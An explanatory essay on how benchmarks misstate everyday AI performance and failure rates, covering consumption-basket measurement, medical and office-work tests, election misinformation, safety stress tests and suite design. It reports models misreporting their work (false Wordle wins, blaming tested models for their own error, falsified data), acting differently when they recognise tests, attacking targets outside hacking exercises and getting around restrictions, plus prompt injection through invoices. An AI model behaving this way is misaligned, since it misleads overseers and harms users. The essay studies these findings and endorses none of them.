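A buyer who has picked the best model can still misjudge how well it does ordinary work. In a July 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that hard tests distort the picture of progress in everyday use. Statisticians measure the cost of living by tracking the price of a basket of things that households buy. Cowen proposed similarly tracking how well models do the things people ask for, such as standard legal advice, homework, travel plans and changes to a recipe. He would weight each use by the time people spend on it or, preferably, by what they would pay for it.

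Cowen strongly suspected that this measure would show much faster progress since late 2022 than the hard tests did, because everyday answers had become far better and more reliable. He also expected slower progress from then on, because many everyday answers, such as correct legal advice, were already so good that a better model couldn't add much.

An invented example shows how both could be true while scores on hard tests keep rising. It follows three generations of a model.

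| | First model | Second model | Third model | Gain from first to second | Gain from second to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 60% | 97% | 99.5% | 37 points | 2.5 points |
| Success on hard tasks | 1% | 20% | 70% | 19 points | 50 points |
| Hard suite (10% easy, 90% hard) | 6.9% | 27.7% | 73.0% | 20.8 points | 45.3 points |
| Everyday basket (90% easy, 10% hard) | 54.1% | 89.3% | 96.6% | 35.2 points | 7.3 points |
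| Later basket (50% easy, 50% hard) | 30.5% | 58.5% | 84.8% | 28.0 points | 26.3 points |

On the everyday basket, most of the improvement comes with the second model, while on the hard suite most of it comes with the third. If people start giving models harder work, as in the last row, the third model adds 26 points instead of 7. Cowen anticipated this and pointed out that cost-of-living measures have the same problem, since the result depends on whether one uses the old basket or the new one.

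### Has everyday progress slowed?

Nobody measured an everyday basket in 2022, so Cowen's claim about the past is hard to test directly, but the evidence on easy tasks fits it. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested LLaMA models released by 2023, and none got 60% of the easiest tasks right. In January 2025, o1 failed only 0.5% of the platinum questions. The tasks differed, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but the improvement must have been large. At about the same time, o1 scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam.

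Hard tests made progress look slow largely because researchers kept replacing the ones that models had learned to pass, and scores on each replacement started near the bottom. Progress on MATH, which was a hard suite when it came out, was very fast, with the best score rising from below 10% to over 90% by January 2025.

Some evidence supports the slowdown too. Mowshowitz's impression is that Claude Fable 5.2 is little better than Claude Opus 5.5 for household purposes, as Cowen would have predicted. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. They left out government and real estate because they wanted to test fields where the strongest models would matter most. But their claim about price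 is a judgement about value for money, and a task may not justify the price either because a cheaper model does it equally well or because the result isn't worth much.

The basket has also changed since Cowen wrote. More people now give coding agents day-long jobs, so their ordinary use includes work on which models can still improve a lot. Even on easy tasks, the third model's gain of only 2.5 points means it makes a sixth as many mistakes. Cowen's slowdown is therefore most plausible for someone who wants a recipe or a travel plan, where a slightly imperfect answer does little harm.

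### Hard and common medical cases

Testing the same system on both hard and common cases makes it easier to see what a hard suite distorts. Microsoft made this comparison for a study in the journal *Science*, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft tested it on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on common cases from American emergency departments.

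A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the accuracy of MAI-DxO and the doctors. For the hard cases, it gives separate figures for doctors with and without textbooks and internet searches.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Lead of MAI-DxO | Doctors' failures for each failure of MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, doctors without reference materials | 83% | 22% | 61 points | 4.6 |
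| Hard, doctors with reference materials | 83% | 36% | 47 points | 3.8 |
| Emergency department | 80% | 47% | 33 points | 2.7 |

The system's advantage over doctors is smaller on the emergency cases than on the hard cases, whichever figure we use for the doctors on the hard cases. A reader who saw only the hard cases would overestimate its advantage on common ones. News coverage makes this mistake easy. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) leads with the finding that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. On the emergency cases, it was 1.7 times as accurate.

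The lead shrank because the doctors did better and the system did slightly worse. The system got 80% of common cases right, although its 83% on very difficult cases might have suggested a score near 100%. The *New England Journal* cases are hard for doctors but may be easier for a model trained on a great deal of text about rare diseases. The emergency records may also contain less of the information needed to settle on one diagnosis, which would lower any system's score.

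The hard cases also exaggerate the system's advantage. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese technology report, points out that specialists or teams of doctors normally handle such cases, but Microsoft compared the system only with generalists. It attributes much of the system's improvement to the models it runs on, the best of which were GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the results don't come only from how Microsoft arranged the agents.

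The common cases weren't necessarily easy, since the doctors misdiagnosed more than half of the emergency cases. The cases were also simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they didn't show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

### Regular work at a research organisation

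Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly. In an earlier, small test described in its *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave models some of his own tasks, and they failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a larger test in October 2026, six models each did 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

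The two leading models averaged 65%, meaning their work met that share of the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues regard this as failure because they would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it. A model can meet most of the requirements and still finish very little work, because small error rates accumulate over a job's requirements as they do over its steps.

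The failures had several causes. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while the human designer's was clean and simple. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models, even though its own token limit had caused them. More background information might have helped with the chart, but the experiment went wrong because of poor judgement. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

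The conditions were also stricter than those in most offices, where a new employee can ask for feedback on a rough draft. One round of feedback might have raised the models' scores considerably, though someone would have had to spend time giving it.

Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI has partly automated that step of its daily work. Removing the task is a sensible way to keep the test useful, but the same kind of filtering makes other suites hard. If all tasks counted equally, adding a twelfth task with full marks to the other 11 would raise an average of 65% to about 68%.

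The chart task also shows why Cowen's slowdown may not apply to work that has to meet a standard. If a chart meets nine of ten requirements, someone has to check and fix it. A model that meets all ten saves that person's time, even though its score rises only from nine to ten. Progress measured by answer quality could therefore look slow for years and still suddenly change how an office works.

Models with better benchmark scores haven't yet passed that point on the remaining tasks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 166. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's tasks in November, none met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

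The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a similar gap between partly and fully finished office work. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the benchmark's 91 tasks. Weaker models missed whole files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several sources. These omissions are harder for a manager to catch because the work looks complete.

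*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gave each model the role of an office trainee with two to six tasks, such as auditing transactions or attending a meeting, some of which interrupted others. The instructions deliberately left out essential details, such as a password or the contents of a manual, and the model had to find them in the files or ask a simulated colleague. The best model, GLM-5, completed 45% of the tasks, though it passed 72% of the checkpoints along the way. GPT-5.1 completed 23%. Newer models would probably do better, but most hard suites supply such details, so they don't test whether a model will ask for them.

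### Wrong answers about voting

Looking up the voter registration deadline is much simpler than planning an experiment. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots real voters' questions on behalf of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story, 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

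Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four (Perplexity and three Google products) must have given such answers about 7% of the time on average. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. In one such error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

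The nonprofit found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. If difficulty were the main problem, the chatbots should mostly have failed the same questions. It is also hard to explain the results by a lack of general ability, since Anthropic's recent models lead many hard suites. (The study tested consumer products, which don't always run a company's strongest model.)

Outdated information is a more likely explanation for many of the errors. A model learns from text collected months before anyone uses it, and election dates and rules change. Even a very capable model can't work out a new deadline by reasoning, so it has to look the deadline up or tell the user that it lacks the information. Whether it looks the deadline up depends partly on the company that runs the chatbot, which decides when the chatbot can search the web and what instructions it gets about elections.

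McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic told NPR some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website. If so, the interface explains little of Claude's error rate. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. In a separate NPR test, four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pressed. Meta responded to NPR's questions with a general statement, and SpaceX didn't respond.

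The voting results seem to conflict with *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), a favourable early review in which Mollick writes that the model's weaknesses are no longer about simple errors or invented facts. Both may be right, because he tried the newest model on ambitious projects, while the voters' questions went to ordinary products and had answers that could change from one election to the next. A company that builds its own invoice software on a model has a similar problem, because if the tax rate changed last month, the software has to supply the new one.

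### Pictures that people find easy

Models still can't do some ordinary tasks even when they have all the information. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) created 85 realistic pictures for tasks that require looking back and forth several times. The tasks include counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph and following a tangled rope from end to end to list the labels along it. Three people scored 96.1% on average and took about half a minute per picture.

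The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Extra reasoning helped little. GPT-5.5's score rose from 2.4% with no reasoning to 10.6% at its highest setting, while the cost per picture rose nearly a hundredfold. It had also scored 2.4% without a picture. On tasks that required finding differences between two panels, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at its medium setting and above, and reported that the panels matched. That error would be dangerous when comparing two versions of a wiring diagram.

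Tools helped much more. When models could write and run their own image-processing programs, Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the pictures and GPT-5.5 solved 37.6%. Each picture then took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63. The programs often misread shadows and textures, and the models failed to detect the errors, even when they were obvious in the marked-up picture.

These scores don't measure how often users would meet the problem. The researchers designed the tasks around a suspected weakness and generated the pictures with an image model. All the models date from mid-2026 or earlier. Few people ask a chatbot to trace a rope, but inspecting wiring, comparing heart traces and reading floor plans require similar skills. A business that needs such work should test models on it directly, because their scores on written questions would not have predicted a gap this large.

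### Finding out why a model failed

Difficulty explains only part of the gap between hard suites and ordinary work. Appel and colleagues found in Claude's logs that requests needing a college education succeeded almost as often as those needing less than a high-school education. To find the cause of a particular failure, a tester can repeat the request with one thing changed.

| Change | Likely cause if the model now succeeds |
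|---|---|
| Add the detail that the request left out | Missing context |
| Supply the current official document | Outdated facts |
| Run the same model in another product or with other settings | Product settings |
| Use a stronger model with the same information, tools and settings | Task too difficult for the original model |

The tester should also repeat the original request several times, since an error may disappear even if the request stays the same. If the error persists, the task may be one that no current model can do, as with some of the pictures, or the reference answer may be wrong.

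Suppose a chatbot gets the same 14 of 100 voting questions wrong every time. Giving it the election office's current page corrects 10 of those answers, while switching to a stronger model without the page corrects only two. (These numbers are invented, and some questions may need both changes.) Anyone who judged the chatbot by its score on a hard suite would probably buy the stronger model and still have 12 wrong answers, rather than the four that would remain if they gave the old model the page.

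## Do difficult safety tests show how often a model fails in ordinary use?

Developers test models for mistakes, such as giving a voter the wrong deadline, and also for misconduct, such as helping with a crime, lying about finished work or using a password without permission. They publish many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in one set of simulated office tasks, the model caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data, 3.0% of the time. At that rate, a company running a thousand such tasks a day would have about 30 such outcomes.

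But these office tasks were atypical because OpenAI deliberately gave the model ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, though every task could be completed safely. Other tests in the card start from real conversations that went badly. OpenAI built its "Production Benchmarks" around cases that its existing models didn't yet handle well, after models had scored close to the maximum on an earlier set. It tests for factual errors by reusing conversations in which users had reported one. AI attackers told to defeat past GPT models produced the prompts for one test of resistance to manipulation, so older models score worse on it, as they do on any suite selected for their failures.

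OpenAI warns that error rates on its Production Benchmarks "are not representative of average production traffic", so they don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. Such tests can still show that a failure is possible and whether a new model fails less often than an old one on the same prompts.

### Stress tests compared with real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of ChatGPT conversations, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report failure rates both on OpenAI's challenging prompts and in real use. The table shows six of the nine kinds of disallowed content they compared for GPT-5.4.

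| Disallowed content | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in real use | Stress-test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

Using the 21% for harassment as an everyday rate would be wrong by a factor of 330. No standard correction exists, because the factor ranges from 61 to 1,200 in the first four rows. GPT-5.4 failed more often on the violence prompts than on the sexual ones, but in real use disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violence.

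The last two rows show the opposite error. The model passed every challenging prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, but at a rate of 11.4 failures per 100,000 responses, it would fail 114,000 times in a billion responses.

The challenging prompts were also a poor guide to whether a new model would do better in real use. Across three model releases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Results on the challenging prompts moved in the same direction in only seven of them. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the test couldn't show a change. In another miss, failures on the sexual content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. GPT-5.2 may have been better at the difficult prompts and worse at more common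 ones, though OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods.

The real rates are uncertain too, because an AI model graded the responses. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it adds 10 false cases per 100,000, more than the reported rate for extremism.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues wanted to estimate how often a model would fail in ordinary use before it was released. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next response. Their forecast for each kind of misconduct was the share of these responses that showed it. After release, they checked the forecasts by grading real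 conversations the same way.

Of the 20 categories of failure tracked for GPT-5.4, fabricated facts were the most common in real use, at 322 per 100,000 responses, or about one in 310. The next most common were misrepresenting whether work was complete (259), concealing uncertainty (247) and lying about tools (207). Fabricated facts were about as common as all 11 categories of disallowed content combined, so someone who uses a model for routine work is much more likely to get a made-up fact than, for example, extremist material.

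Forecasts for three models were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The method was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in eight. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might fix.

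The sample also leaves out company accounts, the developer interface and conversations with attached files, such as a request to total an uploaded invoice. Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, but forecasts based on 100,000 older conversations from the public WildChat collection were also useful. They were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

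Real conversations also look less like tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from an evaluation. It classified about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a stress test may give the wrong failure rate even for the difficult situation it imitates.

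OpenAI used a similar simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The next table shows the results alongside those of two stress tests from the same system card.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated office tasks designed to cause mistakes | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Trying to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
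| Serious misconduct in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Minor misconduct in replayed coding tasks | 19.46% | 13.62% |

Serious misconduct is behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. An AI monitor flagged 34 such cases for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra did better in all four rows. It tried to get around restrictions less than a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, its rate of serious misconduct was about half as high, and its rate of minor misconduct was 30% lower.

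The 19% and the 0.063% measure different things, since most of the restrictions in the stress test were low-stakes. The monitor also flagged minor problems, such as exaggerating success, in more than one in eight of GPT-6 Astra's ordinary tasks. The simulation was also imperfect. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models.

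### Failures too rare for a test to catch

The formula for pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, also gives the chance of at least one failure in k tests if you use the failure rate in place of the success rate.

| Failure rate | Seen in 1,000 tests | Seen in 100,000 tests | Seen in 1 million tests | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost certain | almost certain | 1,000,000 |
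| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | almost certain | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 100 |

A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000 prompts, but it would happen about 10,000 times in a billion conversations. Sample size matters in stress tests too. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, the testers would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

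Even a very large sample of ordinary use can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real responses for new kinds of misconduct and found none. They calculated that this rules out, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurs more than about once in 35,000 responses. The calculation assumes that they would have noticed any kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour that occurs just less often than once in 35,000 responses could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion.

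One way to find rarer failures is to test more of the conversations where they are likely. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is risky, and the model fails in one in 10,000 of those and never elsewhere. The overall failure rate is one in 10 million, so 100,000 random conversations would probably include no failures, but 100,000 risky ones would include about ten. As with trick questions, testers could then calculate the overall rate if they knew how common risky conversations were. They would also have to know which kinds of conversations are risky. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this method for future work.

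### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Developers can also extrapolate from the probability of a failure, even if the failure doesn't occur during testing. A model that refuses a dangerous request might agree to it once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability for each prompt in a small test and used the highest values to predict how high it would get in a larger set of prompts.

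Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities usually followed a pattern close to

log(1 / Q(n)) = C / n^k

where C and k are constants estimated from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The tenth-riskiest has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest has a one-in-10,000 chance. These estimate Q(100) and Q(1,000). The base-10 logarithm of 1/Q has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in n, it will be about 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, even though no prompt in the test had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so.

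Jones and colleagues studied requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast how likely the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others was to elicit the information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

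The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% outside the tenfold range must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. These were mostly errors between tiny probabilities, since the average difference was under two percentage points. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

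Failures can occur even when every prompt carries little risk. If a million different prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by an average factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

They then tried a less hostile setting, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got standing instructions for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast its probability of choosing a harmful multiple-choice answer, such as one that gave it more power, under whichever instructions made that most likely. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no instructions in the small test had pushed that probability above 50%.

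The method requires test prompts that come from the same source as the ones the model will later receive, so it can't predict what happens when users find a new purpose for a model or when attackers change their requests after seeing its answers. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, so forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would go far beyond what they checked.

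### Harm that someone provokes

A model's failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often it will fail when people are trying to make it fail, because they keep looking for a prompt that works. A billing department can face such attacks even in routine work, since a supplier's document could contain hidden instructions telling an agent to send money elsewhere. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 attacks of this general kind. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. A sample of ordinary invoices would probably contain no such attacks. OpenAI likewise recommends traditional tests for severe but uncommon risks, and simulation for the range of problems likely in everyday use.

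A model that passes one stress test can still fail another. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted a second, easier target that the models weren't supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But when the UK's AI Security Institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. The model often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might act differently on real systems.

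The instructions in those 499 runs didn't mention internet access. When the institute revised them to rule out that access more explicitly, the attacks fell to two in 500 runs. Whatever the ordinary failure rate is, anyone who gives an agent access to company systems can apply this result by stating clearly what the agent must not touch.

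## How can a routine-task suite be built, and is it worth having?

A billing department that wants to know how often a model misreads invoices needs a random sample of its own invoices, large enough to catch rare mistakes, and a correct answer for each one. A public suite for routine work would need the same things on a larger scale. Several public suites now contain everyday tasks, but their builders chose the tasks by hand or because models failed them.

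### Everyday suites that already exist

Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025), researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, were early critics of relying on hard tests. In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, they gave Claude control of a computer and had it play 63 daily puzzles of Wordle, which gives players six tries to guess a five-letter word. Claude solved 17 puzzles and wrongly announced that it had won in 42 others. In one game, it typed MASH without first deleting WALK, and the website ignored everything it typed after that, but Claude still reported that it had won.

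Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 34 of the 63 when it had fuller instructions and only had to read a screenshot of the board and suggest words. Many of the agent's failures therefore probably came from the easy parts of the job, such as deleting a rejected word. Perez-Cruz and Shin conclude that a model skilled at the most complex tasks isn't necessarily competent at simpler ones, and that researchers should test complete tasks.

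Perez-Cruz later worked on the Unreasonable Benchmark, published in July 2026. Perez-Cruz and Wang collect basic reasoning questions and everyday tasks, some with pictures, from many contributors. They add questions as people discover new kinds of failure and retire questions that models have learned to solve. They hope that eventually only unreasonable demands will remain in the benchmark, and that people can then trust the models.

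Collecting questions that models fail is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't produce an error rate. Suppose a collection has 100 questions that a model fails. A successor solves 90 of them, so the maintainers replace those with 90 new ones that the successor fails. Its score falls from 90% to 0%, although it may fail far fewer ordinary requests than the old model did. If contributors stopped finding failures, the models might have become dependable, or fewer people might be looking.

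*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) is a suite of about a hundred short tests, chosen without regard to whether models fail them. The researchers run it on 16 models, most of them every day, for around $50 each time. Models have to name a bird in a photograph, read a transit map, find a piece of text in a long passage or decode a word. In the second half of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 73%. But the researchers invented the tests instead of drawing them from a record of what people ask, so this score doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol fails about a quarter of everyday requests.

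*SQBench* (Sun, 2026) has 220 tasks modelled on office work, data analysis, software engineering and fields such as finance and healthcare. Sun states with unusual frankness that they are not a statistically representative sample of organisations' work. The best model's score of 60.5% is useful for comparing it with other models on these tasks, but a company can't conclude from it that the model would fail two-fifths of the company's own work.

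### Defining the workload

The first step in building a representative suite is to decide whose work it should represent. For the billing department, the workload could be every invoice it received in the past year. A public suite might cover everything that small businesses send to a chatbot, though the builders would need access to the chatbot's logs.

Hua and colleagues propose a one-page record that makes such decisions explicit. Its four fields are the kind of work, the conditions under which the model does it, the output the model must produce, and which parts of that output the scoring checks. For the invoices, the department might write that the work is record-keeping, that the model gets a scanned page and the supplier list, that it must produce a correct entry in the accounts program, and that the scoring checks the supplier, date and total.

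Comparing the last two fields shows what the test would miss. In this example, nothing checks the tax code, so the department should either add a check or stop claiming that the test covers the whole entry. Hua and colleagues found a similar gap in a task where an agent uploads a list of users. They wrote three scripts that altered the data and still passed all six official tests, and one extra check caught all three.

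*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a suite, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the suite even when there isn't enough evidence that they differ on the wider population. A billing department that tests models on last year's invoices wants the generalized figure, because it will use the model on new invoices.

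### Drawing tasks without looking at who fails them

The tester should then draw tasks from the workload at random, before any model has tried them. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both pictures and text, shows how much the usual practice of selecting questions that models often get wrong can lower a score. *ARCH-B* generated 2,200 questions, tested four models on them, and drew mainly on the 1,013 that no more than two models got right. The four models averaged 36% on those 1,013 questions. They must have averaged between 57% and 71% on all 2,200, because at least three models got each remaining question right.

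A suite built from real requests still won't represent routine tasks if its builders remove the easy ones. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) takes its tasks from cases that users published online, but it excludes questions that a simple search could answer, which are a large part of what people ask.

Some selection is hard to avoid, because a program can't grade every request and nobody can publish private documents. *RealSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on requests written in the style of real users, keeps only 381 of an original 1,229 tasks. It compares the kept tasks with the dropped ones by how often models solved them, how large a change each required and which software projects they came from. Every routine suite should include a comparison like this, because a model may fail more often on the tasks left out. Suppose testers can grade 80% of a workload. If a model fails 0.5% of that part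 and 3% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 1%, twice what the test shows.

Testers who rewrite documents to protect privacy must also avoid tidying them up. Replacing the names and account numbers on an invoice is harmless, but retyping the invoice would remove the crooked scan and the handwritten correction that may cause the errors.

### Getting the answers right

Once the sample is ready, people have to check the reference answers. For the platinum benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues read only the questions that some model got wrong. They point out that this method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the faulty answer. A tester can estimate how common such questions are by also checking a random selection of the tasks that every model passed.

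The marking also needs checking. Anthropic's 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing each task clearly enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and keeping a worked solution to prove that it can be solved. The guide reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the marking program rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and ran it in a less restrictive program.

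Vendrow and colleagues removed unclear questions, which makes sense if the aim is for every error to be the model's fault. But a routine suite that leaves out unclear requests will make a workload look easier than it is. A better solution is to put them in a separate group, where the right response may be a clarifying question, such as which Anna the user means. The suite also needs clear requests, because otherwise a model could do well by asking about everything. Anthropic had a similar problem with web searches and ended up testing both questions that require a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

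### Running tasks more than once

Repeated runs are useful for finding out whether errors recur, but they can be a poor way to measure how common errors are. If a tester runs each of n randomly chosen tasks k times, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

(B + W / k) / n

where B is the variance of the failure rate between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Repeating runs reduces only the second part.

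Suppose the tester can do 10,000 runs and the model's failure rate is 1%. If every task has the same 1% chance of failure, B is zero, and the standard error is 0.10 percentage points whether the tester runs 10,000 tasks once or 2,000 tasks five times. But if the model always fails 1% of tasks and always passes the rest, W is zero. The standard error is still 0.10 points with 10,000 tasks, but it is 0.22 points with 2,000, because rerunning a task always gives the same result.

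Real workloads fall somewhere in between. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of BIG-Bench Hard questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table set, the models' results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Extra runs of each question would therefore help more on the fallacy set.

It usually makes sense to spend most of the budget on new tasks, then rerun the failed ones and a random selection of the others about five times. The failure rate should count only the first run of each task, because rerunning only the failures and counting later successes would make the model seem better than it is.

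Repeated runs also show that small gaps between models mean little. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 swapped ranks from day to day, and they suggest that models may improve and degrade after release. But the two models averaged 73% and 72%, a difference of about one test. Since no model steadily improved or degraded, ordinary variation between runs seems a more likely explanation.

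### Weighting the results

A simple random sample already has the right mix of tasks. If the tester wants extra examples of a rare kind, they have to weight the results to restore that mix.

Suppose 90% of invoices are standard and a model fails 0.2% of them, while 10% are unusual and it fails 5% of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.68%. A suite with 1,500 invoices of each kind would give a rate of 2.6% if the tester counted every failure equally, nearly four times too high. Weighting each kind by its share of all invoices gives the correct 0.68%. This estimate is also more precise than one from a random sample of 3,000 invoices, with a standard error of 0.12 percentage points instead of 0.15.

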